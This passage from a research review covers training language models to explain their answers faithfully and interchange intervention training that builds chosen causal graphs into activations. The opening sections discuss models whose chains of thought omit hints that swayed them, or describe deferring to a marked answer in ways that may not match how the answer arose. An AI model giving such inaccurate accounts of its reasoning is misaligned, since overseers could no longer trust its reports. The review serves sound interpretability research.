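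For single inserted words, the correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.40 for Qwen3-8B. The results for biased hints are harder to trust because the paper gives exactly the same correlations, 0.664 and 0.607, for another task in which the models only predict whether a hint influenced them. One pair may be a copying error. The researchers recorded which insertions had an influence before training began and did not update that record. They warn that the models' decisions may have drifted towards it, in which case part of the gain would come from changed behaviour and not from better explanations.

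In CST, the chain comes before the answer, so it could be one of the answer's causes. One physics question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a comment marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b only stated that this was the answer. After training, it wrote that the force would only double, that the comment seemed wrong, and that it would follow the comment anyway. The model may now solve the problem in its chain and then defer to the comment. It could also select the marked option as soon as it reads the comment, and write the rest because training rewarded such chains. The simulator would make the same prediction in both cases.

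The rewriting step makes this question more pressing because every rewritten chain for an influenced answer describes the model reaching its own answer and then giving it up. Nobody checked whether the original model had done this. The account correctly implies what the model would answer without the cue, which is all the simulator needs, but it could be wrong about how the model reached its answer.

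Changing "I will follow the note" to "I will keep my own answer" would test whether the decision to defer was a cause of the answer, but Hase and Potts report no such edits.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* found that a hint can change a model's answer by changing its chain of thought, even when the chain never mentions the hint. A simulator reading such a chain might well mispredict the answer the model would give without the hint.

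Mayne and colleagues argue that accuracy matters whether or not the explanation causes the answer, because more capable models will do more of their reasoning without writing it down. That is a good reason to train for accurate reports, but a report that does not cause the answer gives less protection. Its accuracy depends on a learned match between what the model writes and what it does. Researchers have checked this match only for certain edits, and it was poor for dissuading cues. If the answer has to come from the chain of thought, the text must at least contain the information needed for it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* notes that developers could combine its method with a simulator, since only the simulator changes the reward.

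## Can a chosen causal graph be built into a model's internal activations?

Most methods for training chains of thought evaluate only the model's written reasoning and its answer, not the internal activations that turn one into the other. Geiger and colleagues developed interchange intervention training (IIT) to shape those activations directly. A designer writes a causal model of the task and chooses which network units should hold each variable. Training then makes the network respond to changes in those units as the causal model responds to changes in the matching variables.

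### Swapping part of a calculation

Suppose a network has to add three numbers, and the designer wants it to add the first two before the third. One training step goes as follows:

1. **Write the causal model.** S = a + b, and the answer is S + c.
2. **Choose a place for S.** The designer picks a group of units, for instance 20 units in a middle layer. At first they have no particular meaning.
3. **Run two inputs.** The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, S is 3 for the base and 9 for the source.
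4. **Swap.** In the causal model, setting S to 9 and keeping c at 3 gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, a program runs the base input again but overwrites the 20 units with their activations from the source run.
5. **Train.** If the network does not answer 12, training adjusts its weights so that 12 becomes more likely.

Neither input has 12 as its total, so the network can't get this answer by adding up either of them. The answer after the swap reveals what the chosen units contribute:

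| What the chosen units contribute | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 |
| a alone | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| a + b | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| The whole total | 15 |

The loss adds up the mismatches over pairs of inputs:

loss = sum over all (base, source) of ℓ(causal model's answer after the swap, network's answer after the same swap)

Here ℓ is an ordinary measure of error, such as cross-entropy. Gradients also flow back through the swapped activations, so each update changes how the network processes both inputs. Designers can add this loss to the usual task loss. The loss does not specify how the 20 units encode S, so they may represent 9 with any pattern of activation.

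### What a loss of zero guarantees

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model agree. If they agree for every ordered pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. Geiger and colleagues prove that zero loss guarantees this, because the loss is a sum of non-negative terms and each term is zero only when the two answers match. Agreement can also be complete when the loss is above zero, as happened with their small "A and B" network.

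The guarantee covers only the inputs in the sum. If a, b and c are single digits, there are 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs, and the guarantee does not extend to an input such as (40, 2, 3). In practice, researchers train and test on a sample of the pairs, and the loss rarely reaches zero. The guarantee also covers only one variable at a time, so if a graph has several intermediate variables, agreement on each separate swap does not ensure agreement when two are swapped together.

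Zero loss also does not show whether the network has done the addition by the time it reaches the chosen units. If those units only held copies of 4 and 5, and a later layer did the adding, the answer after the swap would still be 12.

The model can also still rely on shortcuts in the training inputs. Suppose every problem came with a hint that correctly stated a + b. Units that copied the hint would pass every swap, because the source's hint always equals the source's sum. To prevent this, the designer would have to include problems with wrong hints, as in counterfactual data augmentation. This is easy here because the causal model gives the right answer for any numbers.

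### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues tested IIT on three tasks. In the first, an image shows four handwritten digits in a square, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. Some digits never appeared in certain positions during training (for example, 1, 2 and 3 never appeared at the top right), and the test images used these missing combinations. The researchers assigned each of the four digits in the image to one quarter of an early layer. The table gives results on test images in per cent.

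| Training | Right answers | Swaps that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Classifiers that read the digits from the chosen units | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Data augmentation | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| IIT | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| IIT and classifiers | 96.0 | 96.6 |
| IIT without swaps between positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |

Much of the success came from swapping activations between positions, as the last row shows. In the full method, the activations for a 1 at the top left could replace those for the top-right digit, so later layers received a 1 there although no training image had one. Without these swaps, IIT failed almost completely. Data augmentation, which moved pieces of the images between positions, gave most of the same benefit. The two methods are more similar than they sound, because activations in such an early layer still resemble pieces of the image. Assigning the digits to later layers did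 not work.

In the second task, a network reads a command and a map and must produce the moves that take an agent to an object. The table shows the percentage of move sequences that were entirely correct on four kinds of unfamiliar problem.

| Test | Ordinary | Classifiers | IIT | IIT and classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New combination of colour and shape | 56.0 | 76.9 | 74.1 | 80.4 |
| New combination of size and shape | 41.7 | 39.5 | 65.7 | 74.8 |
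| New direction | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 14.7 |
| Longer routes | 5.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 25.8 |

IIT alone hardly helped with new directions, and its lead on longer routes could be due to chance, since there were only three runs per method. Combining it with classifiers helped on all four tests. Training with a classifier makes the units more likely to contain a variable but does not require the network to use it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) illustrate this difference in *pyvene*, a software library for such interventions, by looking for where the language model Pythia-6.9B stores the gender of a name before writing "he" or "she". A classifier could detect the gender almost everywhere in the network, but swaps changed the pronoun in far fewer places.

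In the third task, BERT had to label sentence pairs as in SNLI, for example "every baker eats some bread" and "some baker does not eat bread". Geiger and colleagues assigned the relation between the two verb phrases to units above the verb. When they used layer 6 or later, IIT brought both accuracy and agreement after swaps close to 100%. Data augmentation also gave perfect accuracy, but agreement stayed very low. The network trained on augmented data might still represent the relation elsewhere, which this comparison did not test.

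### Using another network as the causal model

Nobody can write out a causal model for language in general, so *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2021) uses a larger network instead. A small student model learns to imitate a teacher, the 12-layer BERT. The researchers pair the student's layers with groups of the teacher's layers. In both models, they replace the activations for some words in one sentence with activations from another sentence, then train the student to match the teacher's output after the swap.

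The table compares ordinary distillation with the version that pairs all the student's layers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, GLUE is a set of language understanding tests, and SQuAD tests question answering.

| Student | Perplexity | GLUE | SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, ordinary | 29.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 |
| 3 layers, with swaps | 24.9 | 69.4 | 70.5 |
| 6 layers, ordinary | 15.7 | 75.8 | 80.0 |
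| 6 layers, with swaps | 13.6 | 76.7 | 81.3 |

These gains are consistent over 15 runs but modest. The best variant improved on GLUE by 1.3 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 1.77%. The paper also reports that the three-layer student's exact-match score on SQuAD rose from 26.04 to 58.72, but the 26.04 is probably a copying error, because the same number appears in the next row as a perplexity.

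The gains may not come from a shared causal structure, because every swap also gives the student another teacher output to learn from. The main results do not include how often the student and teacher agree after swaps. If the student did learn the teacher's structure, it would also learn the teacher's shortcuts.

Causal proxy models apply the same idea to explanation. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses them to estimate how a classifier's predicted star rating for a restaurant review would change if, say, the service had been good. The proxy is a copy of the classifier with a group of units assigned to each of four concepts: food, service, noise and ambiance. In training, the proxy processes a review that complains about the service, while a program replaces the values of its service units with those from an unrelated review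 that praises the service. The proxy learns to match the original classifier's prediction for a version of the first review that a person has edited to praise the service.

The error is the distance between the predicted and actual change in the classifier's output. For BERT, the proxy's error was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method. The proxy also predicted ratings about as well as the original classifier, so it could replace that classifier and explain its own predictions.

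A second kind of proxy had no assigned units. It read the review followed by a special token for "service: positive", and its error was also 0.45, so predicting the effect of an edit does not require the chosen internal structure. The structure did help separate the concepts. When the researchers traced influence through only the noise units, "loud" was the word that counted most against a good rating. The separation was imperfect, since the service units also responded to "delicious".

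### Steering attention towards causes

A looser way to put causal knowledge inside a model is through attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. In *CAT* (Causal Attention Tuning), Han, Zhao and colleagues (2025) have an assistant language model mark which earlier words each word in an answer depends on. If 20 bald eagles, 15 harpy eagles and 30 crowned eagles total 65, "65" depends on the three numbers. People write only a few examples for the assistant to follow.

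For each marked word, let C be the average attention to its causes and N the average attention to all other earlier tokens, both averaged over every layer and attention head. The added loss is

penalty = max(0, α − C/N)

With α at 0.2, a word whose causes get a tenth of the average attention has a penalty of 0.1, and the penalty disappears once they get a fifth. This is a mild requirement. Language models tend to give a lot of attention to a few meaningless tokens, which raises N.

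In the main test, models predict cancer risk from a list of attributes. Body weight affects the risk and clothing size does not, but the two rise together in the training data and not in the test data. Across three models and two fine-tuning methods, CAT raised accuracy on these tests by an average of 7.6 points. The paper highlights a rise from 64.5% to 90.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, but much of that gain comes from one unusually low score for ordinary fine-tuning, which scored 86.3% with less training data and 88.3% with more. CAT scored about 89% with both of those amounts of data. On standard mathematics and reasoning tests, the average gain was 1.6 points.

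CAT is not a causal regulariser in the strict sense, because its loss involves no intervention. A token can get a lot of attention but contribute little, and information about clothing size can still reach the answer through other tokens whose representations already contain it. The shifted test does show that the models relied less on clothing size. But someone who knows that clothing size is irrelevant could also shuffle it in the training data, and the main comparisons don't test this, because they compare CAT only with ordinary fine-tuning. Han and colleagues tested no model with more than 10 billion parameters.

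### When nobody knows the right graph

IIT needs a causal model before training starts. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) used an unusually good one, a simulator of blood sugar in type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. The network had 13 modules, one for each variable in the simulator. Its predictions had smaller errors with IIT than with ordinary training at all four times tested, from 30 minutes to two hours after a meal.

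The patients in this study were virtual, however, and came from the same simulator, so the graph was correct by construction except where the researchers had deleted terms from the simulator's equations to remove two feedback loops that their network could not represent. They warn that IIT will impose a causal model whether or not it is correct.

For most requests to a chatbot, no such simulator exists. Even when a graph is easy to write, it may not be the only good one. A network that computes a + (b + c) gets every total right, but training it to match the graph for (a + b) + c would penalise it.

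A network could instead discover its own structure without being given a graph. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, calls this self-interventional learning. The system disables or replaces its own components, individually and in pairs, and records how its performance changes. It then learns to predict the effects of interventions it has not tried.

Tomaszewski tested this on a small artificial network with components whose roles he had fixed in advance. As the number of pairs tried rose from 4 to 56, the average prediction error fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148. The predictions identified critical, redundant and replaceable components, but did not reliably identify components that matter only in combination. Choosing changes to the network based on the predictions worked better than choosing at random, but not significantly better than remembering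 the results of earlier trials.

This approach can only describe the structure a network already has. In a model that copies the user's guess in the stamps problem, it would find that the units carrying the guess are critical, but someone would still have to decide that those units should not be critical.

### Influence from outside the chosen units

IIT detects a second route to the answer if that route overrides the chosen units. A network that also computed the total elsewhere, and answered from there, would still output 6 after the swap. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that IIT misses some influences because it never changes the units outside the graph.

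Suppose the chosen units hold a + b, but two other units also feed into the answer, one holding a and the other −a. These two cancel, so every swap of the chosen units gives the right result. But changing only the unit that holds a from 1 to 4 makes the answer to (1, 2, 3) 9 instead of 6, so the network depends on something that is not in the graph.

Gupta and colleagues' remedy, Strict IIT, adds a second kind of swap. It overwrites parts of the network that have no variable assigned to them, and penalises any change in the answer:

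strictness loss = sum over all (base, source) of ℓ(right answer to the base, network's answer after swapping an unassigned part)

With the strict version of IIT, small transformers were trained to implement known programs until they passed every swap of both kinds on held-out inputs. In comparable networks trained with plain IIT, some parts outside the graph still had large effects on the output. Like plain IIT, the strict version gives assurance only for inputs like those in training, so a part outside the graph could still affect the answer to an unusual input.

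Strict training can also fail. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used it to make networks for 30 more programs, and 21 of the networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs. Gupta and colleagues had more success with 59 programs from the same collection, so these 30 may have been harder.

All these networks are tiny by current standards. One of the more complex ones in *InterpBench* has six layers and represents each token with 64 numbers. The *pyvene* library lets researchers apply IIT to ordinary language models, but nobody seems to have published results for a model the size of a current chatbot. Such a model would need a graph for each task, and each graph would need its own place among units that also serve thousands of other tasks.

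### Mappings flexible enough to fit anything

Researchers can also use causal abstraction to analyse a network after ordinary training. The analyst proposes an algorithm and looks for its variables in the activations. A variable may be spread over many units, so the analyst trains a reversible map from the activations to new coordinates. The analyst then swaps some of those coordinates between inputs and converts the result back into activations. If the network then answers as the algorithm would, the analyst concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

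Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this conclusion is worthless if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network, provided that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- every layer preserves all the information about the input;
- every layer has some setting of its activations that leads to each possible answer;
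- the network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

A complex enough map can compute a + b itself, because the activations for (1, 2, 3) still identify the input. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the network answer 12, even if the network never adds a and b separately.

The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues used sentences like "Ann and Bob found a mango, and Bob gave it to", which should continue with "Ann". Their algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. With a complex map, it matched untrained language models with random weights in 100% of swaps. With a linear map, limited to rotating or reflecting the activations, agreement was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it rose roughly as the model learned the task.

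The complex maps had partly memorised the names, and agreement was low when the test used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues therefore suggest that generalisation should be central to such analyses. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

This objection applies less to IIT because the designer fixes the map before training. The designer assigns the variable S to 20 particular units, with no trained conversion in between, and training changes only the network. In another of Sutter and colleagues' tests, simple maps like this generally matched worst, so a high score is hard to get by accident. If the network answers 12 after a swap, its own weights produced that answer, and the network runs on the same weights in normal use.

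But the network's own layers can memorise, just as a complex map can. A large network might learn the right response to each training swap without learning a general rule for combining S and c. Swaps between unfamiliar inputs are therefore the best test. The result on handwritten digits is encouraging, since 94.9% of swaps matched on combinations missing from the training images.

Designers also regain some freedom to fit an arbitrary algorithm if they try several places for a variable and report the best. Geiger and colleagues compared six layers of BERT and found that the choice strongly affected performance. Choosing among six layers gives far less of this freedom than training a complex map does, but designers should still confirm the result on inputs they didn't use to choose the place.

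IIT can establish that a network follows the chosen graph on the inputs tested, but not that this is the only graph that describes it, even when a fixed map passes tests on new inputs. As *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found in a small network, a second algorithm may fit equally well, perhaps in other units.
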